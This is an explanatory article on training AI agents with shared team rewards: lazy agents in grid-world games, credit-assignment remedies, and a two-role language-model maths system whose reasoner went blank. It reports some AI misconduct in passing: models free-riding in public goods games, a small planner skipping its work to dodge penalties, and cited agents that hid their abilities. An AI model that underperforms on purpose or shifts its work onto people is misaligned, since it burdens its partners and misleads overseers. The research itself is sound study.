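# AI agents trained on shared reward and the work they leave to their human partners

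## Shared reward, effort, and three ways work can move to the human

In machine learning, a shared reward, or team reward, is a single score that every member of a team receives in full, whoever earned it. Developers can use one to train an AI agent (a program that takes actions to complete a task) to work alongside a person. The agent and the person both score if the task succeeds, and neither scores if it fails. The appeal is that the agent cannot raise its own score at its partner's expense. But because the score doesn't depend on who did the work, an agent can score very well beside a human who does nearly everything. The question is whether, and under which conditions, training on a shared reward teaches agents to leave work to people.

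The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts it to favour actions that led to high reward. The result is a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each situation. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. A human partner's fatigue therefore affects the policy only if it changes the reward.

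When there are several agents, each can have its own reward or they can all share one. Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with football. Players who care only about winning share a reward, and they will pass whenever a pass makes a goal more likely. If each player also gets a bonus for every goal they score, some will shoot when they should have passed, and the team game becomes what the field calls a mixed-motive game. Assistance games start from shared reward. In these games, a human and an assistant have the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on.

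When two agents share a reward, both receive the same score even if one does something useful while the other gets in the way, and neither can tell from the score which of them helped. Working out how much each agent's actions contributed is called credit assignment. When it goes badly, one agent can end up inactive while its partner does the work, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent challenge for teams of language models too.

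Reinforcement learning needs far more practice runs than most people would sit through, so researchers often train the agent with a program that stands in for the person, called a human model or user simulator. Unlike a person, the simulator doesn't get bored or quit. Unless the reward includes a penalty for the simulator's effort, the agent can rely on it heavily without losing any reward.

### Free-riding needs a private cost

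Free-riding, in economics, involves a motive, which makes it a poor label for an idle agent, though some of the technical literature uses it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists "free-riding" and "lazy agent" as one failure, in which a sub-agent contributes next to nothing and receives equal credit. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses the example of students who share one grade on a project while the professor cannot see who worked. A student may rationally hold back and rely on the others. But the student has a reason to do so only because they want a free evening as well as the grade.

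Economists first studied shared reward without treating effort as a burden. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) describes the theory of teams that Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner had developed, in which members hold different information but pursue a common goal. Such a team has no incentive problem because its members have no conflict of interest. Groves then considers employees who care only about their pay, and shows that a fixed salary plus any positive share of the organisation's payoff, however small, is enough to make them act as a team. A tiny share is enough because employees in this model don't mind effort, so they have no reason to hold back.

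Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, put the cost in, and the result changed completely. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes with the same title, gives the argument in full. Each of $n$ people chooses an effort $a_i$. Together they produce an output $x(a)$, and nobody can observe anyone else's effort. Person $i$ ends up with

$$\pi_i = s_i(x(a)) - v_i(a_i),$$

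where $s_i$ is the part of the output that goes to $i$ and $v_i$ is what the effort costs $i$ personally. The parts have to add up to the output.

The best result for the group maximises output minus everyone's effort costs. At that point, a little more effort from person $i$ adds as much to output as it costs $i$. Person $i$ will freely choose that effort only if $i$ receives all of the extra output, which means $s_i$ must rise by 1 whenever output rises by 1. This must hold for every member, but the parts add up to the output, so their increases add up to 1 and cannot each be 1 when there are two or more members. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, then gives a longer proof that covers the rest, so no way of dividing the whole output can make the efficient efforts stable.

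Suppose two partners can each do a job that adds 10 to their joint income and takes effort worth 6. They split the income evenly. A partner who does the job gains only 5, so neither does it, although each job would have left the pair 4 better off. Holmstrom's remedy is to stop balancing the budget. In Border's example, every member receives a payment that more than makes up for their effort if output reaches the efficient level, and nothing if it falls short. Somebody outside the team then has to keep the money, and UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) suggests a venture capitalist.

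An agent with a purely shared reward differs from Holmstrom's partners in two respects. First, its reward has no effort term $v_i$, so any improvement in the score, however small, favours working. Second, it has no budget to balance. A reward is a number in a computer, so both team members can receive the full 10, whereas business partners would have to split it. The proof shows that this is impossible with money. Even if effort subtracted 6 from the agent's reward, it would still gain 4 by doing the job.

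That last step assumes the partner's behaviour is fixed, so if the agent idles, its job stays undone. If the human instead steps in whenever the agent stops, an agent whose effort costs 6 saves the 6 and still collects the 10. This is free-riding in the full economic sense, and it requires both a cost on the agent's own effort and a partner who does the work the agent leaves.

Effort lowers an AI agent's reward only if someone designs the reward that way. A designer might subtract a point for each step or for computing time. Effort is penalized if it lowers the reward in this way and unpenalized if it does not. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the broader legal argument that AI agents arguably lack human self-interest and that their failures often come from a lack of competence. I would not rely too heavily on that hedged claim, because the evidence is mixed. *Teaming Up with AI* mentions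 agents that hid their true abilities or pursued a goal at their user's expense.

The human in the pair, by contrast, fits Holmstrom's model well and has a clear motive to free-ride. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models paid workers who check an AI assistant's output. Effort is a burden to the worker but raises the chance of catching the assistant's errors. The strategy that takes the least effort is to submit whatever the assistant produced.

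### The games in which language models did free-ride

Two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict all this, since language models in them free-rode openly. The payoffs explain why they do not.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members, and each player kept whatever it had not contributed. With all seven in one group, a player gave up 1 token for each one it contributed and got back about 0.23. Players could also choose a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The prompts gave the rules and the history but no goal.

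Among models built to reason at length before answering, o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases and o1-preview in 51%, though the o1-preview figure comes from a single run. The four conventional models never contributed so little. In one justification, o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But o3-mini, another reasoning model, produced no free-riders at its medium setting and mostly made middling contributions.

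Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a simpler one-shot game. Four players start with 100 points each and either keep them or give them to a project, which doubles them and splits the result four ways. Over 100 trials, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 times and its reasoning model o1 only 20 times. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed 100 times without reasoning and twice with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, from 99 to 93. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o reason in steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% at fifteen steps. In one of those trials, the model's steps ended with an instruction to "ensure self-interest", which was not in the prompt.

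The prompt included a private account. Giving 100 points returned 50 to the giver, a loss of 50. If every player were scored on the group's total instead, the same gift would turn 100 points into 200 and raise every player's score by 100, including the giver's. A model that calculates its own best move would keep the points under the original rules and give them away under a shared reward. The experiments tested what existing models do when a prompt offers them something to keep, and no one trained these models on the game's payoffs.

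In newer models, even the link with reasoning looks doubtful. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models. Their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma, another game with individual payoffs, ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its reasoning ability did.

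### How work can reach the human anyway

An agent with no motive to free-ride can still leave its partner with the work. This can happen in three ways, which call for different remedies.

The agent may never learn to contribute. Policy gradients, a common family of learning algorithms, make each action more or less likely according to the total reward that tends to follow it. If the partner finishes the task whatever the agent does, that total is the same for every action and the average adjustment is zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages work. If the agent's clumsy early attempts get in the partner's way, training pushes it towards keeping still.

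Work can also move to the human when the agent learns well but its objective is flawed. If the objective counts success but not human effort, the agent loses nothing by using an hour of the person's time for a slightly better result. An objective that penalizes only the agent's effort is worse, because every task that moves to the human then reduces the penalty. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) studies teams of learning agents under a shared constraint. It uses one number to set the size of the penalty and a set of shares, usually equal, to set how much of it each agent receives in training. The paper covers only artificial agents, but designers make the same kind of decision when they choose whose effort an objective penalizes and who receives the penalty.

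Finally, the human may be the better choice for the work, even when everyone's effort is counted. In that case, the agent isn't shirking by handing the work over, just as a surgeon's assistant isn't shirking by handing over the scalpel.

A worked example separates these cases. Success at a task is worth 10 points. The agent succeeds 90% of the time with effort equivalent to losing 1 point, and the human succeeds 95% of the time with effort equivalent to losing 3. The agent decides who does the task, and training pushes it towards whichever choice scores higher.

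| What the objective counts | Human does the task | Agent does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Success minus the agent's effort | 9.5 | 8.0 |
| Success minus both efforts | 6.5 | 8.0 |

If the objective counts only success, the agent should hand the task over, for a gain of half a point. Counting the agent's own effort as well raises that gain to 1.5. If the objective also counts the human's effort, which is 3 points, the agent should keep the task, for a gain of 1.5. The objective doesn't need to measure the human's effort exactly. As long as it counts the agent's effort in full and more than half of the human's, the agent should keep the task.

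The human succeeds 5 percentage points more often than the agent but spends 2 more units of effort, so the human becomes the right choice once success is worth more than 40. At 50, the human's full score is 44.5 and the agent's is 44.0, so the agent is right to hand over the task even when effort is counted fairly.

With the same numbers, an agent can fail to learn even when its objective is correct. Early in training it might succeed only 20% of the time, for a score of 1.0, compared with 6.5 when the human does the task. At that skill level, handing over is the better choice. But if the policy settles there, the agent collects 6.5 every time and never gets the practice that would have raised its score to 8.0. Weighting the human's effort correctly in the reward would not help much. The agent needs a reason to keep trying, or a partner who sometimes declines to take over.

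### What would count as evidence

The agent's behaviour looks the same in every version of the example where it hands over work to the human. The team's success rate also rises from 90% to 95%, so a study that reports only team scores would record this shift of work as an improvement.

Effort shifting is a change in the agent's behaviour that raises the work its partner must do to reach the same result. Evidence of it therefore has to include a measure of human work, such as minutes, actions, corrections or questions answered. Counting a simulator's actions is a start, but it is a weak guide to how tiring or annoying those actions would be for a person. Because the definition refers to the same result, the success rate has to be reported too, to show whether ten extra minutes of work rescued a failing project or changed nothing.

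The measure also needs a baseline, because a person who does 70% of the work may have done 90% before the agent arrived. The most informative baseline is the same agent before the training, or an agent that differs only in its reward, tested on the same tasks with similar partners. An ablation, which repeats an experiment with one component removed, can provide this comparison if the component is the shared reward or the effort penalty. A comparison with people working alone tests whether the agent helps at all, which is a separate question.

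Explaining a rise in human work also requires knowing the training objective. The agent may never have learned its part, the reward may not have counted the person's time, or the division of labour may be sensible. The rise could also have nothing to do with training, for instance if people started bringing the agent harder tasks.

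## The lazy agent in two-player grid worlds

The clearest examples of an agent that never learns its part come from small computer games with no human players. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) coined the term "lazy agent" in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, while training pairs of agents at DeepMind on a shared reward. When a single learning program controlled both agents in a maze, it learned to play with one agent working and the other doing almost nothing.

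They explain this through exploration, which means trying actions whose results an agent can't yet predict. Once one agent has found a useful routine, the other agent's experiments mostly get in its way, which lowers the team score. Training therefore discourages the second agent from experimenting, so it never learns how it could contribute.

Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. One player happens to become the better scorer. The other player's shots produce fewer goals on average, so it learns to stop shooting. If the better player scored from 30% of shots and the worse one from 10% (invented numbers), each shot the worse player took in its teammate's place would lower the team's average score by 0.2 goals. The training signal is accurate at that moment, but a player that stops shooting also stops improving, and this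 one might have reached 30% too.

The example goes back to simulated robot football. Hausknecht (2016), in *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two attackers to score in an undefended goal, which one attacker can manage alone. A single program controlling both attackers used only one. When each attacker had its own network but the two networks shared some layers, both joined in. With an opponent on the pitch, the attackers still didn't learn to pass and relied on solo attacks. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement*, a later robot-football study, reports learners that did cooperate, so solo play isn't inevitable in this game.

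### The games and the learners

Sunehag and colleagues built three games to test remedies. Each takes place in a small maze, where an agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch of squares. The agent can step in four directions, turn left or right, shine a harmless beam of light, or stand still.

| Game | Event | Points for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Either agent reaches its goal at the far end of the map | 1 |
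| Fetch | Either agent picks up an item | 3 |
| Fetch | Either agent brings the item back to the drop-off point | 5 |
| Checkers | The sensitive agent eats an apple | 10 |
| Checkers | The sensitive agent eats a lemon | −10 |
| Checkers | The other agent eats an apple | 1 |
| Checkers | The other agent eats a lemon | −1 |

In Switch, the agents start at opposite ends of the map, and if they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out. In Fetch, both start on the same side of the map and the items are on the other. The best plan is to alternate, so that one agent reaches the pickup point as the other returns to the starting side. In Checkers, a wall of lemons stands between the agents and the apples, and the less sensitive agent should clear a path and leave the apples to its partner.

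Individual scores would be a poor way to spot a lazy agent in Checkers, because the sensitive agent's partner should be eating the lemons, and it loses a point for each one. If the sensitive agent eats a lemon and then an apple, the team scores 0. If the partner eats the lemon first and the sensitive agent eats only the apple, the team scores 9.

None of these scores includes a penalty for effort, so an idle agent isn't free-riding. Its laziness must come from the learning process.

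The experiment compared three kinds of learner. A centralised learner receives both agents' views and picks both actions. Independent learners each see only their own view and treat the other agent as part of the environment, so they can mistakenly credit their own actions for points their partner earned. If an agent is facing a wall when its partner, out of sight, drops off an item, the 5 points count in favour of facing the wall. Value-decomposition learners, the paper's own proposal, learn to split the team's expected score between the agents.

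Optional features such as communication channels brought the number of designs to nine. Sunehag and colleagues tested them on seven tasks: Switch and Fetch on three maps each, and Checkers. They ran each design ten times on every task, for 50,000 episodes per run.

### Splitting the score between the agents

Value decomposition assumes that the team's value is roughly a sum of individual values. For two agents,

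$$Q(h^1, h^2, a^1, a^2) \approx \tilde{Q}_1(h^1, a^1) + \tilde{Q}_2(h^2, a^2),$$

where $h^i$ is everything agent $i$ has seen and done so far, $a^i$ is its next action, and $Q$ estimates the reward the team will go on to collect. Each agent's network produces its own term. Training compares the sum with what the team actually earns and corrects both networks together.

Nobody labels which agent earned the points, but agent 1's network receives observations that show agent 1 nearing the drop-off point, and agent 2's network often doesn't. The 5 points therefore end up mostly in agent 1's term. When Sunehag and colleagues plotted the two terms during a game of Fetch, each generally rose before its own agent's pickups and drop-offs. During play, each agent takes the action with the highest value in its own term, and together these actions give the highest sum.

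Value decomposition clearly beat both alternatives, with or without the extras, but it didn't eliminate lazy agents. They reappeared in Fetch on the one-corridor map when each agent had its own network, probably because a clumsy agent in the only corridor blocks the skilled one. If so, the low value of entering the corridor is accurate, like that of the weaker footballer's shot, and dividing the score correctly will still discourage the agent from entering while it is clumsy.

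What did help was running both agents on the same network, or sharing weights. Anything the network learns from one agent's trips is then available to the other. Sunehag and colleagues call the resulting property agent invariance and write it as

$$\pi(p(\bar{h})) = p(\pi(\bar{h})),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the list of both agents' histories, $\pi$ is their joint policy and $p$ swaps the agents around. If the agents trade histories, they also trade behaviour, so neither can be the permanent idler just because of which agent it is.

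Agents that shared weights and each received a role label learned one-corridor Fetch perfectly. The label also helped in Switch, where two identical agents have trouble settling which one should back out of a corridor. Shared weights were a problem in Checkers, where one agent's points are ten times the other's.

Sunehag and colleagues attribute lazy agents to each agent's limited view. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) gives this some support. In a version of the arcade game Space Invaders where agents could see everything, independent learners did no worse on a team reward than on individual rewards. The test is a weak one, though, if a clumsy player in Space Invaders does little to hinder its partner.

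### Paying each agent for the difference it makes

An older remedy changes the reward itself. A difference reward pays an agent the team's score minus the score the team would have had without that agent. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) writes it as

$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}),$$

where $z$ is what happened, $G$ is the team's score and $z_{-i}$ is the same history without agent $i$'s contribution.

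Suppose one agent in Fetch makes a full trip, earning 3 points for the pickup and 5 for the drop-off, while its partner stands in a corner. The team would have scored 0 without the first agent and still 8 without the second.

| Reward scheme | Agent that made the trip | Agent in the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 8 | 8 |
| Difference reward | 8 − 0 = 8 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

Somebody has to decide what "without" means. The usual answer is to replace the agent's action with a default one, such as standing still, and then to simulate or estimate the result. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, point out that this takes extra simulations and that a sensible default can be hard to choose. Their method, COMA, uses a critic instead. This is a network that sees the whole game during training and estimates the value of any combination of actions.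 COMA scores an action by comparing it with the average of everything the agent might have done:

$$\text{credit}_i = Q(s, a^i, a^{\text{others}}) - \sum_{b} \pi^i(b \mid h^i)\, Q(s, b, a^{\text{others}}).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a^i$ is the action agent $i$ took, and $a^{\text{others}}$ is the other agents' actions, which stay fixed. The policy $\pi^i$ gives the probability that agent $i$ chooses each possible action $b$ given its history $h^i$. The sum is called the counterfactual baseline.

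Suppose the agent in the corner stands still 90% of the time and enters the corridor 10% of the time. If the team scores 8 when the agent stands still and 16 when it enters, the critic's baseline is the expected score, 8.8. Entering is 7.2 above the baseline and standing still is 0.8 below it, so training makes the agent enter more often. But if the agent is still clumsy and blocks its partner when it enters, the team scores 0 and the baseline is 7.2. Entering is then 7.2 below the baseline and standing still is 0.8 above it, so training makes the agent stay in its corner more often, even though the critic is perfectly accurate in both cases.

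COMA can't avoid this, because its baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning. The baseline is the same whichever action the agent takes, so its average effect on the update is the baseline multiplied by the sum of the changes in the action probabilities. That sum is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline does remove noise from the other agents' behaviour. This can greatly help an agent that would earn more by working but can't tell, though it doesn't help the weaker footballer. COMA clearly outperformed similar methods in battles from the video game StarCraft.

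Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, saw a related failure in the Climb Game, a simple test from 1998. Two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they earn 11, but if one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 30. When the partner chooses at random, the first action averages −6.3, while the third, which never leads to a loss, averages 1.7 for one agent and 3.7 for the other. Learners with a centralised critic often settled on a pair of actions that earns 7. Their critic differed from COMA's, but the partner's exploration made the best action look wrong in much the same way.

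Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that adding up difference rewards step by step also leaves the average update unchanged. This is true for a single decision but not for longer games such as Checkers. When the less sensitive agent eats a lemon, its action changes the score by −1. When its partner later eats the apple behind the lemon, the less sensitive agent gets a difference reward of 0 because its action at that step doesn't affect the score. Step-by-step difference rewards would therefore push it to stop clearing lemons. COMA can avoid this because its critic estimates the score from the rest of the game. An assistant faces the same problem whenever its help raises the score only through what its partner does next.

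*Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) uses a blunter method, multiplying the team reward by a factor $c_i$, which is 1 if agent $i$ helped cause the reward and 0 if it didn't. This does change what an agent earns for idling. In one of the paper's games, four agents hunt prey, and it takes two agents to make a catch. An agent receives credit only if it had prey in view just before the capture.

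Pina and colleagues first wrote such rules by hand and then trained a network to detect the causes. The network's output matched the rules in 67% to 95% of cases, depending on the game. Most of its mistakes gave credit to agents that hadn't earned it, which an ordinary shared reward does anyway.

They also counted what each agent did, which is more direct evidence of laziness than the team scores from the maze games. In a StarCraft battle between teams of five, only two of the five independent learners fired a shot, while the other three wandered around. With the causal detector, all five contributed. The weakness of the hunting rule is that it rewards agents for being nearby, so an agent could collect the full reward by watching two others make the catch.

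Researchers still use difference rewards for teams of language models. According to *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026), these rewards reduce the noise from free-riding.

### When either agent could do the job

In Fetch, two agents can collect more than one agent can alone. In many other jobs, either partner could do all the work, and value decomposition can then fail in the opposite direction. Bhustali and colleagues trained four agents to maintain a system with four parts. Each agent could inspect its own part, repair it or leave it alone, and all four shared the costs. They varied how many parts had to work for the system to run, and compared the agents with a near-optimal plan computed centrally.

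The decentralised methods cost on average 0.3% more than the plan when the system needed all four parts, and 10.3% more when any one part was enough. Both value-decomposition methods were practically optimal when every part was needed, but the better of the two lost about 12.5% when one part was enough.

A one-move game explains part of this. Two parts have failed, and repairing either would get the system running. Say a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 10. The team's reward is then:

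| | Partner does nothing | Partner repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does nothing | −10 | −2 |
| Agent repairs | −2 | −4 |

Repairing gains the team 8 if the partner does nothing and loses it 2 if the partner also repairs. Value decomposition has to give each of the agent's actions a single value, whatever the partner does. Bhustali and colleagues prove that if training weighs all four outcomes equally, an agent's preference for repairing is half the breakdown cost minus the repair cost, which here is 10/2 − 2 = 3. The same is true of the partner, so both repair, and the team's total repair cost is 4 instead of 2. The failure in this game is duplicated work rather than idleness.

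Results were more mixed in the full simulations, where some agents repaired too much and others mistimed their inspections or ran too high a risk of breakdown. In the system that needed only one working part, the near-optimal plan maintained two parts and let the two with the costliest repairs decay, so two agents were right to be idle. But one method maintained only one part even in its best run, which left idle an agent that should have been working and cost about 7% more than the plan. Every agent in that method had access to the whole team's information, so a limited view can't be the only cause of idleness.

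### A person as the partner

Weight sharing fixed the problem in one-corridor Fetch, but a person can't share weights with an agent. Value decomposition is also poorly suited to human partners. An agent could learn a term for the person, but the method works only if both partners then choose the actions that maximize their own terms, and a person won't necessarily do that.

Difference rewards and COMA look more promising because they vary only the agent's action and hold the partner's fixed. Neither requires retraining the partner, but both need many practice games, which in most projects are played with a human model. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) found in simulation that agents performed best with the human model they had trained with. In an experiment with 300 recruited workers, results were better when the agent's design also accounted for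 people's beliefs about an AI's intentions.

The harder problem is that people adapt. Suppose a person in a game like Fetch goes for the item whenever the agent doesn't, and gets it home ten steps later than the agent would have. If each step of delay takes 1% off the value of a reward, the person's trip is worth about 7.2 points instead of 8, so idling reduces the agent's reward by only 0.8. COMA's critic estimates the value of the rest of the game, so its estimate for idling would include the reward from the person's trip. A difference reward that replays the whole trip without the agent would include it too, and would give an agent that does all the work only 0.8. If a failed trip earns nothing, an agent that succeeds less than 90% of the time gets more reward on average by standing still.

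Withholding the agent's reward for items that the person fetched, as Pina and colleagues might do, would stop rewarding the agent for idling. Depending on the rule, it might also teach the agent to hover near the person. Subtracting the person's effort from the reward is a more direct fix. If the person's trip counts as 3 points of effort, the value of idling falls from 7.2 to 4.2, and the agent has a strong incentive to learn the route.

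People can make up for a partner that is no help. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), a volunteer and a robot had to reach a target that neither could reach alone. They reached it in the first test trial, when the learning agent was still acting completely at random, so the team's success was not evidence that the agent had learned anything. This result comes from a single volunteer and is weak evidence of how often people can do this.

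People seem to do more to make up for a partner when the stakes are high. *The art of compensation* (2022) modelled mixed groups that had to reach a common target, with adaptive players standing in for people. These players contributed more when the AI members contributed little and the risk was high, and cut back when the AI members were already doing enough. Contributing reduced their own payoff, so unlike the agents in the maze games, they had a motive to leave work to others.

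Real people don't always succeed in covering for an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), participants who had to pass through rings with an AI teammate used their controllers more than members of all-human teams did, but their teams performed worse. The researchers interpret the extra controller use as an attempt to make up for the AI's perceived shortcomings.

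## Two language models solving mathematics as a pair

A language model can end up with an idle partner even when the partner is a copy of itself. In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) split the work of solving mathematics problems between two roles. The planner, which they call the meta-thinking agent, chooses an approach, monitors progress and changes the approach when something goes wrong. The reasoner carries out the steps. The two take turns until the planner writes a marker that ends the work, and the reasoner then gives the final answer.

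One network plays both roles, and only the instructions at the start of the conversation specify which one it is playing. Each role has its own transcript, in which the other role's messages appear where a user's messages normally go.

The pair earns 1 point if the final answer is correct and the planner has ended the work properly. An overlong reply ends the exchange with no points, but there is otherwise no penalty for writing. A reasoner that stays idle therefore isn't free-riding, since it avoids no penalty for effort.

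Training raised accuracy from about 55% to 70% on the practice problems, and by about 5% on average across seven sets of test problems. It was also fragile, and under some limits on the length and number of turns, the model repeated itself at great length or sent empty replies after a few turns.

Wan and colleagues also saw a planner stop contributing. In a simpler version with one message per role, the planner could break the problem into parts, rewrite it or pass it on without comment. A planner with 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, soon passed every problem on without comment, apparently because this avoided penalties for badly formatted output. That benefit brings its behavior closer to free-riding. A planner with 8 billion parameters adapted its choice to the difficulty of the problem.

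### The reasoner goes quiet

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) found that ReMA's reasoner began sending blank replies, or copying and summarising what the planner had written. The planner ended up doing nearly all the mathematics.

One problem is to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the repeated L but missed the second E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoner sent a blank message. The planner then declared the work finished, and the reasoner gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260. In a pair that Zhang and colleagues trained with their own method, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the reasoner identified both L and E.

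Blanks are easy to spot, but a copy can look like work. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much each message influenced the next one. A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. They blocked all attention to one message and compared the model's predictions for the next message with and without it. Their measure of the difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has the standard form

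$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the next word $w$ when the model can use the message, and $Q(w)$ is its probability when it can't. Suppose the planner is about to write either "correct" or "wrong". If the reasoner's message raises the probability of "correct" from 50% to 90%, the divergence is about 0.37. If the message changes nothing, the divergence is 0. A copy should score low too, because the planner can still read its own original.

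They compared four versions of the pair on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Pair | Influence of the two roles | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Both substantial | 75.0 |
| Trained with ReMA | Planner dominates | 74.4 |
| ReMA with a prompt against trivial replies | Gap narrows, reasoner still weaker than in the untrained pair | 75.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | Both substantial | 78.4 |

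The untrained pair had the same roles, so the reasoner's loss of influence is good evidence that training made it idle. It is less clear how much harder the planner had to work, because influence measures only whether the partner uses a message. A long message can score low, and a wrong calculation can score high if the partner relies on it.

The scores are weaker evidence that idleness did any harm. A drop from 75.0 to 74.4 is three problems out of 500. Wan and colleagues had also published the same two figures for different arrangements, 75.0 for a single model reasoning step by step and 74.4 for a pair that used separate copies of the network and exchanged one message each.

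With a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised the average score over seven test sets from 50.2 for the untrained set-up to 52.0 for the ReMA pair. But adding a partner made the system worse than a model working alone, since a single model that Zhang and colleagues trained by itself scored 55.1.

### Dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the learning rule, a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same mathematics problem many times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward across all the attempts, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Every message in an attempt, from either role, receives the same advantage. Training makes a message more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

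The rule also divides each message's effect by the number of turns in the exchange, to stop long exchanges from counting for more than short ones. Let $Z_t(\tau)$ be the push that turn $t$ of exchange $\tau$ would give the network without this division, and let $T(\tau)$ be the number of turns. The actual push is

$$g_t(\tau) = \frac{Z_t(\tau)}{T(\tau)}.$$

Now take a short exchange $S$ and a long exchange $L$ that begin identically and earn the same reward. The theorem compares the sizes of their pushes:

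$$\frac{\|g_t(S)\|}{\|g_t(L)\|} = \frac{T_L}{T_S} \cdot \frac{\|Z_t(S)\|}{\|Z_t(L)\|}.$$

If one exchange has 2 turns and the other has 5, the first fraction is 5/2, or 2.5. When the two pushes are equal before being divided by the number of turns, the message in the shorter exchange changes the network 2.5 times as much as the message in the longer one.

During the first 20 training steps, exchanges with blank replies or copies had fewer turns on average than exchanges without them. Because blank replies tend to occur in short exchanges, training strongly reinforces them when the planner then gets the answer right on its own.

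The theorem describes how strongly training pushes the model, and the direction of the push depends on whether the answer was right. Zhang and colleagues write that training penalises a short failure less than a long one. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller number increases penalties as well as rewards.

For example, suppose the model attempts a problem eight times. The reasoner sends a blank in four attempts and does real work in the other four, and each approach succeeds twice. The advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If blanks always lead to 2 turns and work always leads to 5, the positive and negative advantages cancel out within each approach, so the division creates no preference for blanks.

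Now suppose the two failures with a blank last 5 turns. The two successes reinforce blanks by 2 × 1/2 = 1, while the failures discourage them by only 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. The net effect favours blanks by 0.6, although they work no better than real replies. Dividing by the number of turns can therefore teach laziness if exchanges with blanks take fewer turns when they succeed than when they fail. The published turn counts do not separate successes from failures, so they don't show whether this happened in ReMA.

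### Rewarding influence and fresh starts

The remedy has three parts. Zhang and colleagues removed the division by turns and added two scores to each message's advantage:

$$A^{\text{step}} = \tilde{A} + 0.1\,\tilde{C} + 0.1\,\tilde{R}.$$

Here $\tilde{A}$ is the advantage from the final answer, $\tilde{C}$ is a score for the message's influence, and $\tilde{R}$ is a score for useful restarts. All three are on a common scale, so the final answer still has the most weight.

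The influence score is adapted from the Shapley value, a player's average contribution over all the teams the player could join. Calculating this for every message would take far too many extra runs, so Zhang and colleagues instead collect messages with nearly the same meaning from different attempts. For each one, they measure how much hiding it changes the probability of the message that came next, then average the results to limit the effect of any one wording. The formula as printed gives a negative score to a message that made the next one more likely. Adding this score to the advantage would discourage influence, so the sign is presumably a misprint.

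Livelier conversation can leave the reasoner stuck on its own earlier mistakes, so it can restart by writing a marker that discards its previous replies and returns it to the planner's instructions. To score a restart, Zhang and colleagues hide those replies and measure how the probability of the final answer changes. The restart scores +1 if hiding them makes a correct answer more likely or a wrong answer less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. The model seldom restarted on its own, so they first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted bad reasoning followed by a restart.

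The full method averaged 58.4 on the seven test sets, above both the ReMA pair and the model trained alone. Training was also steadier. ReMA's reward fell to zero after about 150 steps, and its reasoner's influence approached zero over the run, while under the new method the influence of both roles kept rising. The new method rewards influence directly, so the gain in accuracy is better evidence than the rise in influence that the reasoner's messages had become useful.

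The ablations removed one part at a time from the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Version | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Division by turns restored | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| No influence score | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
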